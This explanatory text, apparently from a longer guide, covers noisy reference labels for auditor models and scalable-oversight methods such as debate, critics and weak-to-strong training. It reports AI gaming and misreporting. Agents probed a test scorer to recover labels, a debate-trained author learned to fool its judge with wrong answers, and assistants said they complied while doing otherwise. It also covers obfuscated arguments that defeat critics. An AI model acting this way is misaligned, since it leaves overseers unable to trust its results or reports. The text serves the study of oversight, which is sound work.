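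Good controls can't determine what mark an essay deserves when experts disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that three examiners marked 1, 7 and 8. The first examiner accepted the conclusion but gave minimal credit because the answer never cited the section of the law that decided the case. Three language models noticed the same omission but treated it as minor, giving 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Their marks were close to one another but didn't match any examiner's. An auditor trained on the first examiner's marks would learn to treat a missing citation as a serious error, while one trained on the third's would probably learn to accept it.

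## How good the reference labels must be

An auditor trained on one examiner's marks learns that examiner's habits, along with any plain mistakes in the labels. Even a 3% label error rate can do harm, depending on how it compares with the base error rate.

### Wrong labels when errors are rare

Suppose the shop has another base model that marks messages as urgent or not urgent. It is right on 98% of 10,000 messages, and the clerks' labels are wrong on a random 3%. Since there are only two categories, a wrong label makes a correct output count as an error and an incorrect output count as correct.

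| | Recorded as errors | Recorded as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 488 | 9,512 | 10,000 |

The record puts the error rate at 4.9%, more than twice the real one, and 60% of the recorded errors are the clerks' mistakes. With a base error rate of $\varepsilon$ and a label error rate of $\eta$, the false share of the recorded errors is

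$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\eta + \varepsilon\,(1-\eta)}.$$

Exactly half of the recorded errors are false when the labels are only as accurate as the base model ($\eta = \varepsilon$). To bring the false share down to 10%, the clerks could mislabel only about one message in 440. The requirement gets stricter as the base model improves. If the model were right 99.5% of the time and the clerks made mistakes at the same rate as before, 86% of the recorded errors would be false.

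Random label errors make a good auditor look poor. An auditor that flagged exactly the 200 wrong outputs would have a measured recall of 40%, because the record contains 294 "errors" that it rightly ignored. Its AUROC would also suffer. If $a$ is the share of recorded errors that are false and $b$ is the share of recorded successes that are really errors, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)\,(1-a-b).$$

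The last factor is about 0.40 here, so the perfect auditor scores 0.70 and one with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.62. The perfect auditor still ranks higher, but a larger test set is needed to tell the two apart.

Training suffers less, provided there is enough data. An auditor that fits the record well learns to give an output with a real error probability of $p$ the score

$$g = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,p = 0.03 + 0.94\,p.$$

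This rises with $p$, so the ranking is still correct, but the scores are too high for most outputs. If the shop checks everything with a score above 4%, as its costs suggested earlier, it will check every output with a real error probability above 1.1%. With little data the ranking suffers too, because 294 false errors scattered at random can obscure what the 194 real ones have in common.

### Mistakes that the labels and the base model share

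The opposite problem arises when the labels are wrong on the same messages as the base model. This can happen if the clerks see the model's output before they decide and tend to accept it, or if the labels come from a language model that makes similar mistakes.

Suppose the clerks overlook 120 of the 200 errors in this way and make no other mistakes. Their labels are now 98.8% accurate, better than before, and every error they record is real. But they record only 80 errors, so the base model appears to be right 99.2% of the time. An auditor that flags only those 80 gets perfect precision and recall, although it misses most of the errors, while one that flags exactly the 200 real errors has a measured precision of only 40%. The worse auditor scores higher, and it would also do so on a larger test with labels from the same source.

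Label accuracy alone doesn't show which problem the shop has. If 300 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and none of them fall on the base model's errors, the record contains 500 errors, 300 of them false. If the wrong labels match all 200 of the base model's errors, the record contains 100 errors, all of them false.

### Label errors that follow a pattern

Clerks seldom make mistakes at random. For instance, they may skim long messages and mislabel those more often. In the next example, the base model is still wrong on 2% of all messages and the clerks on 3%.

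| Messages | Number | Base model wrong | Clerks wrong | Recorded as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,000 | 1.0% | 12% | 12.8% |
| Short | 9,000 | 2.1% | 2% | 4.0% |

An auditor trained on this record learns to rate outputs on long messages as three times as likely to be wrong as the rest, when they are half as likely. It has learned to predict the clerks' errors instead of the base model's. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident in these ratings.

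A second clerk would expose many of these mistakes, because two people who skim a message won't always misread it in the same way. *Systematic bias* is harder to detect. If the shop's written instructions wrongly classify reports of overheating plugs as not urgent, every clerk gives the same wrong label. When the base model correctly marks such a message as urgent, the record shows an error, and the auditor learns to flag outputs like it. If the base model was also trained on the clerks' labels, it will usually repeat their mistake, and the record will show no error.

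### Correcting the training loss

For random label errors there is a mathematical remedy. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, change the loss so that the label errors cancel out on average. Let $\rho_0$ be the chance that the record marks a correct output as an error, and $\rho_1$ the chance that it marks a real error as correct. Write $\ell_1 = -\log g$ for the usual loss on an error and $\ell_0 = -\log(1-g)$ for the usual loss on a correct output. The corrected losses are

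$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\rho_0)\,\ell_1 - \rho_1\,\ell_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\rho_1)\,\ell_0 - \rho_0\,\ell_1}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1}.$$

Suppose the auditor gives a correct output a score of 0.1. With clean labels, its loss would be 0.105. With both noise rates at 3%, the corrected loss is 0.035 if the recorded label is "correct" and 2.373 if it is "error". The recorded label is "correct" 97% of the time, so the weighted average of the two losses is again 0.105. The corrected losses for wrong outputs also average to the clean-label loss, so with enough data the auditor learns what it would have learned from clean labels.

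The method has three weaknesses. Because each formula subtracts a term, the corrected loss can become negative, and it has no lower limit. A flexible auditor can drive it down indefinitely by memorising the record. A developer may prefer to train the auditor in the usual way and then convert its scores with

$$p = \frac{g-\rho_0}{1-\rho_0-\rho_1},$$

which is the same correction applied afterwards.

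The developer must also know the noise rates, and small mistakes about them matter when errors are rare. Suppose the true base error rate is 2% and the shop assumes that its clerks are wrong 3% of the time. The corrected estimate of the base error rate is 3.0% if the clerks are actually wrong 4% of the time, and 1.0% if they are wrong 2% of the time.

Finally, the rates must be the same for all cases with the same true answer and output. If clerks overlook urgency more often than they wrongly report it, the shop can use separate rates for "urgent" and "not urgent" outputs. But no single pair of rates is right for both the long and the short messages above. The correction also cannot recover errors that the labels share with the base model.

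### Finding the wrong labels

Another approach is to look for the wrong labels themselves. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a procedure that needs only the existing labels and a classifier's out-of-fold probabilities. For the shop's original three categories, it works like this:

1. For each category, take all the messages with that label and average the probability the classifier gives to it. This average is the category's threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0.9 for delivery, 0.8 for refund and 0.6 for fault.
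2. For each message, find the categories whose probability reaches their own threshold. If there are several, keep the most probable. If there are none, leave the message out of the count.
3. Count the messages for each pair of given label and apparent category. A message labelled delivery with a fault probability of 0.65 counts as a probable fault. A message labelled delivery with a refund probability of 0.75 doesn't count as anything, because 0.75 is below the refund threshold.
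4. Scale the counts to match the number of labels in each category. If 1,000 messages have the label delivery and the procedure counted 700 as delivery, 10 as refund and 40 as fault, multiply each by 4/3. About 53 of the 1,000 are then probably faults.
5. Remove the most suspect cases and train again on the rest, giving more weight to categories that lost many cases.

Separate thresholds for each category are useful because classifiers give some categories higher confidence scores than others. A single threshold would reassign too many messages to the categories whose scores are inflated.

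The procedure assumes that label errors depend only on the true category. Northcutt and colleagues defend this with the example of a leopard, which people are more likely to mislabel as a jaguar than as a bathtub. They found several label errors in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that researchers had presumed to be error-free. In ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile". They also found that ImageNet has two categories for the same swimsuit. Some of these cases are faults in the list of categories rather than annotators' mistakes, since a missile is a kind of projectile and two categories for the same swimsuit leave annotators no correct way to choose between them. Removing the suspect images before training moderately improved the accuracy of image classifiers.

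*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) still regarded confident learning as the state of the art among methods that select suspect cases. In a second-model audit, however, its last step, removing the suspect labels, can do serious damage. The procedure flags a label when a classifier confidently disagrees with it. If that classifier is the base model, a confident error by the base model looks exactly like a wrong label. In the earlier example of a model with 85% accuracy, 450 of its 1,500 errors on new cases had a top probability above 0.9. Automatic removal would delete many of these from the auditor's record, so the auditor would never learn about the errors that the base model's own confidence does not reveal. A developer should therefore use a different classifier or send the suspect labels to a person instead of deleting them.

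### Tests that reject correct programs

Two audits that OpenAI published in 2026 show how bad a widely trusted set of reference judgements can be. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired program, and its answer counts as correct if it passes tests that the model doesn't see. In 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three engineers to each problem, and discarded the defective ones.

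The new audit, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gave the function another name would fail.
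- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous defects.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole collection. It corresponds to 82 defective problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 are defective. But failures matter most to an auditor, and the best published score, 80.9%, leaves about 95 of them, so defective problems could account for much of the remaining error rate. An auditor trained on these test results would learn partly to recognise errors and partly to recognise repairs that didn't use the names the tests required.

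Passing a defective test can be equally misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its written reasoning drew on memorized release notes for the software, which mentioned the parameter that the hidden tests required. For such problems, the error label reflects whether the model's training data included the fix.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection with 731 public problems, but withdrew that advice after auditing the collection too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first picked out 286 suspect problems. Agents based on Codex then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken problems. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspect problem and counted 249 as broken. Overall, OpenAI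 estimates that about 30% of the collection is broken.

The labels here clearly err in both directions, failing some correct repairs and passing some incomplete ones. The engineers named inadequate tests, which let an incomplete repair pass, as the main defect in 9.4% of all the problems, while the agents did so in only 4.1%. The best models fail about 144 of the 731 problems, fewer than either the engineers or the agents counted as broken, so these models must be passing at least 56 broken problems.

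The two reviews are not fully independent. Both covered only problems that the filter had picked out, so both counts omit defective problems that it missed. The engineers could also consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. A LessWrong forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes an audit of the entire collection in which 15–24% of the problems were judged unsolvable. This figure is lower, but it covers only ambiguous descriptions and overly narrow tests, not tests that let bad repairs through.

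### When annotators disagree

A label can be wrong only if there is a right answer, which some messages may not have. Competent people sometimes read the same message carefully and still disagree about whether it is urgent, and relabelling it won't settle the matter. Researchers usually measure such disagreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance in the same way as error consistency. *Fleiss' kappa* extends this to more than two raters. Both equal 1 for full agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

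Kappa depends on the question raters are asked. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated answers from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Pairs of raters had an average kappa of 0.58 when they judged whether an answer was sycophantic, but 0.21 when they scored it from 1 to 5. An auditor trained to predict the scores would have a much less reliable target than one trained on the yes-or-no verdicts. The 0.58 average omits one pair of raters because one of them gave all 18 of their shared answers the same label and kappa was undefined.

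Training the auditor on proportions is one way to preserve the disagreement. If the base model marks a message as urgent and three of five clerks agree, the auditor's target is 0.4 instead of 0. Its score then estimates the chance that a clerk would object to the output. This method requires several labels per message, and a score of 0.4 can mean either that the case is disputed or that the auditor is unsure about a clear one. For disputed messages, a better definition of "urgent" would help the shop more than another check.

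Better definitions don't always help, though, at least when the raters are language models. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) clarified the written criteria for grading summaries, conversations and medical answers. Five language-model judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human annotators, so their higher agreement was not a sign of better labels.

### Labels that measure something else

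People can also agree on a label and apply it without mistakes even when it measures something other than what the user cares about. Shin (2026) tested this in *Exposure is not manifestation*, using a very small auditor (146 million parameters) that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a language model's replies. Shin collected 720 replies from three models in matched pairs. In each pair, one prompt encouraged sycophancy, emotional dependence or invented memories, and the other asked for honesty.

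Each reply had two labels. *Exposure* records which kind of prompt produced the reply, which the experimenter knows for certain. *Manifestation* records whether a language-model judge found the behaviour in the reply. The judge found it in only 61.4% of the replies to the encouraging prompts, so using exposure as a stand-in for bad behaviour would mislabel about 139 of those 360 replies.

Shin kept the auditor's parameters fixed, trained a logistic regression on its internal activity, and always tested the regression on replies from a model left out of the training data. A large commercial model judged the same replies without further training. The table gives the AUROC of both.

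| Form of the outputs | Label | Small auditor | Large judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's score, judge's yes or no | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.811 |
| Scores from both | Exposure | 0.804 | 0.834 |
| | Manifestation | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Yes or no from both | Exposure | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| | Manifestation | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In the first comparison, the small auditor was better at detecting exposure and the large judge was better at detecting manifestation. Part of this reversal arose because the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, which leave many pairs of replies tied and so lower its AUROC. When both gave scores, or both gave verdicts, the two were statistically indistinguishable on exposure. But in all three comparisons, changing the label from exposure to manifestation moved the gap by about 0.2 in the judge's favour.

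The judge's lead on manifestation may be overstated, because another language model supplied those labels and the two models could make the same mistakes. Shin acknowledges this and calls for labels checked by people. Unlike the judge, the auditor was also trained on examples closer to exposure than to manifestation. The study therefore doesn't establish which model is better at auditing in general. It does show that an AUROC for "detecting sycophancy" means little without knowing how the researchers decided which replies were sycophantic.

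The two also made different mistakes. Flagging a reply whenever either one flagged it raised recall on manifestation from 72% for the judge alone to 88%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 25%.

Having people check labels does not automatically make them better. In *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026), AI assistants were told how to do a task, for example by opening every file individually. They often replied that they would comply, then processed all the files in one batch. Nine people read the text of 29 sessions and judged whether the assistant had followed the procedure. Their agreement was barely above chance (Fleiss' kappa = 0.130), and they correctly identified none of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had followed it.

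The question had a definite answer, even though this looks like a disagreement about standards. The log of the assistant's actions showed which files it had opened, but the nine raters couldn't see the log. A tenth rater who could see it was the only one to come close to the true number of compliant sessions. Adding more raters without the log would have produced a more stable majority that was still wrong.

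### What better labels cost

Where clerks do make independent mistakes, repeated labelling works well. If each of three clerks is wrong on a random 3% of the urgent/not urgent messages, the majority label is wrong on only 0.26%. The shop can get the same result with less labelling by having two clerks label everything and asking a third only when they disagree, which happens on about 582 messages. Annotators did much the same for the benchmark that Zhang and Martinez used to test language-model judges. At least two people labelled each answer, and a third settled disagreements.

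Relabeling only the messages where the label and the base model's output differ costs even less. The table compares these options for the 10,000 messages.

| Method | Extra labels | Real errors recorded | False errors recorded | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per message | 0 | 194 | 294 | 60% |
| Two labels, and a third if they differ | 10,582 | 199 | 26 | 12% |
| Two more labels where label and output differ | 976 | 194 | 17 | 8% |

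The last method removes almost all the false errors for less than a tenth of the extra work. But it can only change labels in the base model's favour, because it never examines messages on which the label and the output agree, so it misses any mistakes they share. The shop should also have clerks who have not seen the output relabel a random sample of those messages. This will take the clerks longer, but if they see the output, they may simply approve it again.

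All these figures assume that mistakes are independent. Clerks who follow the same faulty instructions will agree on a wrong label. Zhang and Martinez show that repeated verdicts from one language model are a poor substitute for verdicts from different people.

*Adjudication* means having an expert decide the difficult cases with all the evidence available, such as the log in Shin's experiment. It can correct bias as well as carelessness, where an expert can tell what the right answer is. But it takes a lot of human work. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews, and the engineers' part of the SWE-bench Pro audit took 1,430. The original selection of SWE-bench Verified had taken more than 5,000 and still let the defective tests through. OpenAI notes that models can now do much of the searching, which reduces the human work such audits need.

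Most organisations can't afford this for every case, but they can build a small *gold set* of very carefully labelled cases to test the auditor and measure how often the ordinary labels are wrong. A random gold set is inefficient when errors are rare. A random sample of 500 messages would contain about ten real errors, too few to measure recall. It would also estimate the clerks' error rate with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, too wide for the noise correction above.

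A better plan is to have experts check all 488 recorded errors and a random 500 of the recorded successes. Checking the recorded errors separates the 194 real ones from the false ones. The sample of successes would probably also expose shared mistakes on the scale of the earlier example, where the clerks overlooked 120 errors, because it would contain about six of them. If the experts found no errors in the sample, there could still be up to about 57 among the remaining messages, at 95% confidence. An auditor that caught all 194 known errors might then be missing nearly a quarter of the total. Checking 2,000 recorded successes and again finding no errors would reduce the limit to about 14.

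## Scalable oversight of answers people cannot easily judge

Experts can only build a gold set if they can tell which answers are right. For a 200-page proof or a million-line program, they might need weeks to judge a single answer, or be unable to judge it at all. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods for supervising AI outputs that people cannot judge reliably or quickly on their own.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) and describes the problem as supervising systems that may be more capable than their evaluators. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also includes tasks that are merely too costly to check. If a specialist charges £500 to check an answer, 1,000 labels cost £500,000. At a base error rate of 2%, those labels would give an auditor only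 about 20 errors to learn from.

### The argument for a trained auditor

The case for using an auditor on such tasks rests on three premises:

1. Checking an answer is easier than producing it, so people can label some answers they could not have written.
2. An auditor trained on answers that people can check learns a skill that also works on answers they can't check.
3. The auditor does not share the base model's errors.

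Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, since a bug that took a week to find may take a minute to confirm. But better models make mistakes that are harder to spot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which found that the outputs of larger models are harder to criticise. The same study found that larger models are also better critics, so people may still be able to find the flaws with a model's help. That depends on whether models get better at exposing flaws as quickly as their own flaws get harder to see.

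The objection to the second premise is that an auditor can learn a shortcut from easy cases that fails on hard ones. If tidy solutions to school problems are nearly always right, an auditor can score well by rewarding tidiness. Wrong solutions to research problems may be just as tidy, and there would be no labels to reveal the auditor's mistake. One reply is that a large language model already knows a good deal of mathematics, and the labels mainly teach it to apply that knowledge. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a theory in which imperfect labels draw out what a model already knows. Developers can also withhold the labels for the hardest questions that people can still check, and test the auditor on those. Success there is encouraging, but an auditor using a shortcut could pass the same test and fail on harder questions.

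Models often make the same mistakes, and Kim and colleagues found that more capable models share more of them. On tasks that people can't judge, nobody would notice a shared mistake. However, a model that looks for faults can find some that it missed when writing the answer. Elasky and colleagues used the same model to write answers and to criticise them, with a weaker model as the judge. In three of their five pairings, adding the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The critic therefore didn't repeat all of the writer's errors, but this result can't show how many it would also miss on tasks without known answers.

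### Testing oversight when only the experimenters know the answer

Researchers can't test a supervision method on answers that nobody can check, so they use questions with known answers and a judge who doesn't know those answers. In *sandwiching*, the judge is less capable than the model being supervised, and experts or reference labels provide the correct answers. The method has worked if the judge, with the model's help, reaches verdicts close to the experts'.

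One way to make answers hard for a judge to check is to withhold information. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes experiments with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. The models arguing before the judge have read the stories and can show verified quotations from them. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing is right half the time.

These experiments may make a method look more useful than it will be on hard tasks. A quotation can give the judge a missing fact but not the skill to follow a difficult proof. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when the judge can also read the text. Other experiments therefore use people from outside the field, or a weaker model, as judges and let them see all the material. *Synthetic Scalable Oversight* proposes training tiny models in artificial environments that stand in for real problems, which takes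 fewer resources.

### People helped by critics

The most direct way to get better labels is to give people a critique along with each answer. Saunders and colleagues showed that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues later trained CriticGPT to critique code. An ordinary conversation with a model can also help. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could talk to a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. Labelling can also use other tools, such as lie detectors. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) use one to pick out suspicious responses.

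Critics also invent problems, and a person who can't judge the answer may not be able to judge the complaint either. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. A specialist working alone finds 40 of the errors and wrongly rejects 9 of the 900 correct answers (1%). With critiques, the specialist finds 70 errors but believes enough invented complaints to reject 45 correct answers (5%). The share of recorded errors that are actually correct answers rises from 18% to 39%. Whether an auditor learns more from the new record depends on whether the invented complaints follow a pattern it could mistake for a sign of error.

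### Debate before a judge

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Suppose one model claims that an 80-page lease lets the tenant leave early, and the other quotes a clause on page 61 that removes this right. The judge only has to read that clause. The verdict can serve as a label for training an auditor.

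The hope behind debate is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states that this requires models to get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

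Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people, using questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Among participants who instead dealt with a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

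This is weak support for debate. The percentages suggest that the debate group had 92 people, which would give its final accuracy of 57.6% a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started below 50%, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. If the consultancy group had 80 people, as its percentages suggest, the difference between the two groups' final accuracies would not be statistically significant. Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

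Debate did not reliably help language-model judges. Without any attempt to give the judges prior beliefs, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. When similar models discussed their verdicts, judges who were right but outnumbered gave up their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. The pattern was reversed in more diverse groups.

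Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their setup, a model writes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Because the critic can agree, it never has to attack an answer it considers right. They compare this setup with a consultancy, in which the model defends its answer without a critic. The setup with a critic improves *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones.

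| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Share each solves alone (author / judge) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 |

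The gains of 14 points or more are statistically significant, although the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was present and tended to treat the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer can use labelled cases to measure whether it outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks its claims. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky and colleagues, updated in June 2026) adds a test on mathematics and describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

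Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. The critic and the judge came from the same model family in every pairing, and a critic from another family might catch different errors.

Debate can also supply the reward for training a model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the judge. The trained model played both the author of a solution and its critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the author, the author's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the reference answers only to measure the results.

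Without a critic, the author's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to convince the judge with wrong answers. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the reference answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap. The stability may matter more than the higher peak, because a developer without reference answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

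These results depended on a length limit on critiques. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a complicated error properly.

### Breaking a task into checkable parts

A person who can't judge a long answer may still be able to judge each part of it. In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*, in which a person divides a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer those, and the person combines the results. The combined answers then serve as training data for a more capable assistant, which can help with harder questions. The step labels for mathematical solutions rely on a similar division, but those solutions already come in steps.

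Small error rates add up when an answer has many parts. Suppose an answer has 200 parts and a person wrongly rejects 1% of sound parts. The person will then reject at least one part in about 87% of completely correct answers. To keep this share at 10%, the person could wrongly reject only about one sound part in 1,900. Some errors also can't be found in any single part. A building plan can have correct calculations for every floor and still depend on a wrong assumption about the soil that appears in none of them.

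Debate can reduce the number of steps a judge has to check. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is false. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks only that one.

Debate works only if the critic can locate the error. A dishonest author could write an *obfuscated argument*, which is persuasive but so hard to evaluate that even a capable critic can't find the false step. A critic that knew the conclusion was wrong but had to guess at every round would reach the false step only once in 1,024 attempts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed *prover–estimator debate* in 2025 to address this problem. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true without having to name the false one. The practical evidence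 so far is not encouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in this game on tasks with verifiable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory but still describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

If people can't give reliable labels, a developer can still train an auditor on their unreliable ones and hope that it becomes better than its teachers. Burns and colleagues studied this in 2023 under the name *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A small model stands in for the people, and a larger model (the student) learns from its labels. Because the experimenters have reference labels, they can measure the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

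$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on reference labels} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right on 65% of test cases. The student is right on 77% after training on the teacher's labels and on 85% after training on reference labels. The PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the weak labels were as useful as the reference labels. The score is negative if the student ends up worse than the teacher. (The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report is a similar measure, but its zero point is the best result of training without a critic.)

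A student model can surpass its teacher for the same reason that an auditor can learn from randomly mislabelled data. But if the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, a capable student will eventually copy them. Burns and colleagues found that they had to stop training early to prevent this.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an attempt to have AI agents improve such methods. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The three tasks were to choose the better of two chatbot replies, to judge whether a mathematical solution is correct, and to judge whether a program is correct. In the last two, the student is therefore an auditor.

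Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chatbot task, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. The two results are not fully comparable, because the agents were free to invent methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones.

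One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of case. It does this without reference labels, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and whether the untrained student agrees. Suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such cases, the probability of A is

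$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = 0.73,$$

so the method favours A. If the teacher is right on 90% of them, the probability of A falls to 0.31, and the method keeps the teacher's choice. A correction with one fixed error rate would treat both situations alike.

The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for the test cases as often as they liked and got a score each time, so they could fit their methods to the test. One agent repeatedly trained models from different random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed single predictions and used the change in the score to work out the correct labels. In the mathematics task, an agent ignored the teacher and assumed that the most common answer to each problem was right. In the programming task, an agent ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers disqualified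 the entries they caught, but they had not predicted any of these tricks.

Tests on new tasks are more informative. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another had 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, results improved by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, since they tried only a simple choice between A and B. The announcement calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78.

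The experiment also supports the worry that an auditor could learn shortcuts from easy cases. Wen and colleagues included harder mathematics and programming problems to detect methods that exploited quirks of the training data, but some of those methods did well on the harder problems too. Good results on harder questions from the same field are therefore not enough to show that an auditor has learned to judge correctness.

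### Whether judges find the actual error

Most of these experiments count a judge as successful if its verdict is right. But a judge, like the proof verifier, can reach the right verdict for a false reason, and the same reasoning may fail on the next proof. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested whether judges find the real error. They aimed to measure how well models do alone and to provide material for testing debate and other forms of help, which they did not test themselves.

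FindTheFlaws contains five collections of long answers that experts have either confirmed as correct or marked with what is wrong. Four cover medical exam questions, graduate-level science, university mathematics and programming. The fifth covers law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Some errors are mistakes that models made while answering hard questions. In other cases, experts wrote the flawed solutions, or models inserted flaws that people then reviewed.

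Eight models did two tasks. The first was to judge whether an answer or sentence was correct, scored by F1 with "correct" as the positive class. The second was to explain the error in each flawed answer or sentence, and a Claude model judged whether the explanation matched the expert's. The table gives the best model's score on each task and a comparison score, usually from human experts.

| Material | Verdict (F1): best model | Verdict (F1): comparison | Error found: best model | Error found: comparison |
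|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate science | 0.799 | – | 69% | 79%* |
| University mathematics | 0.872 | – | 87% | 91%* |
| Programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Arguments about programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with a right verdict but wrong reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 87% | 87% |
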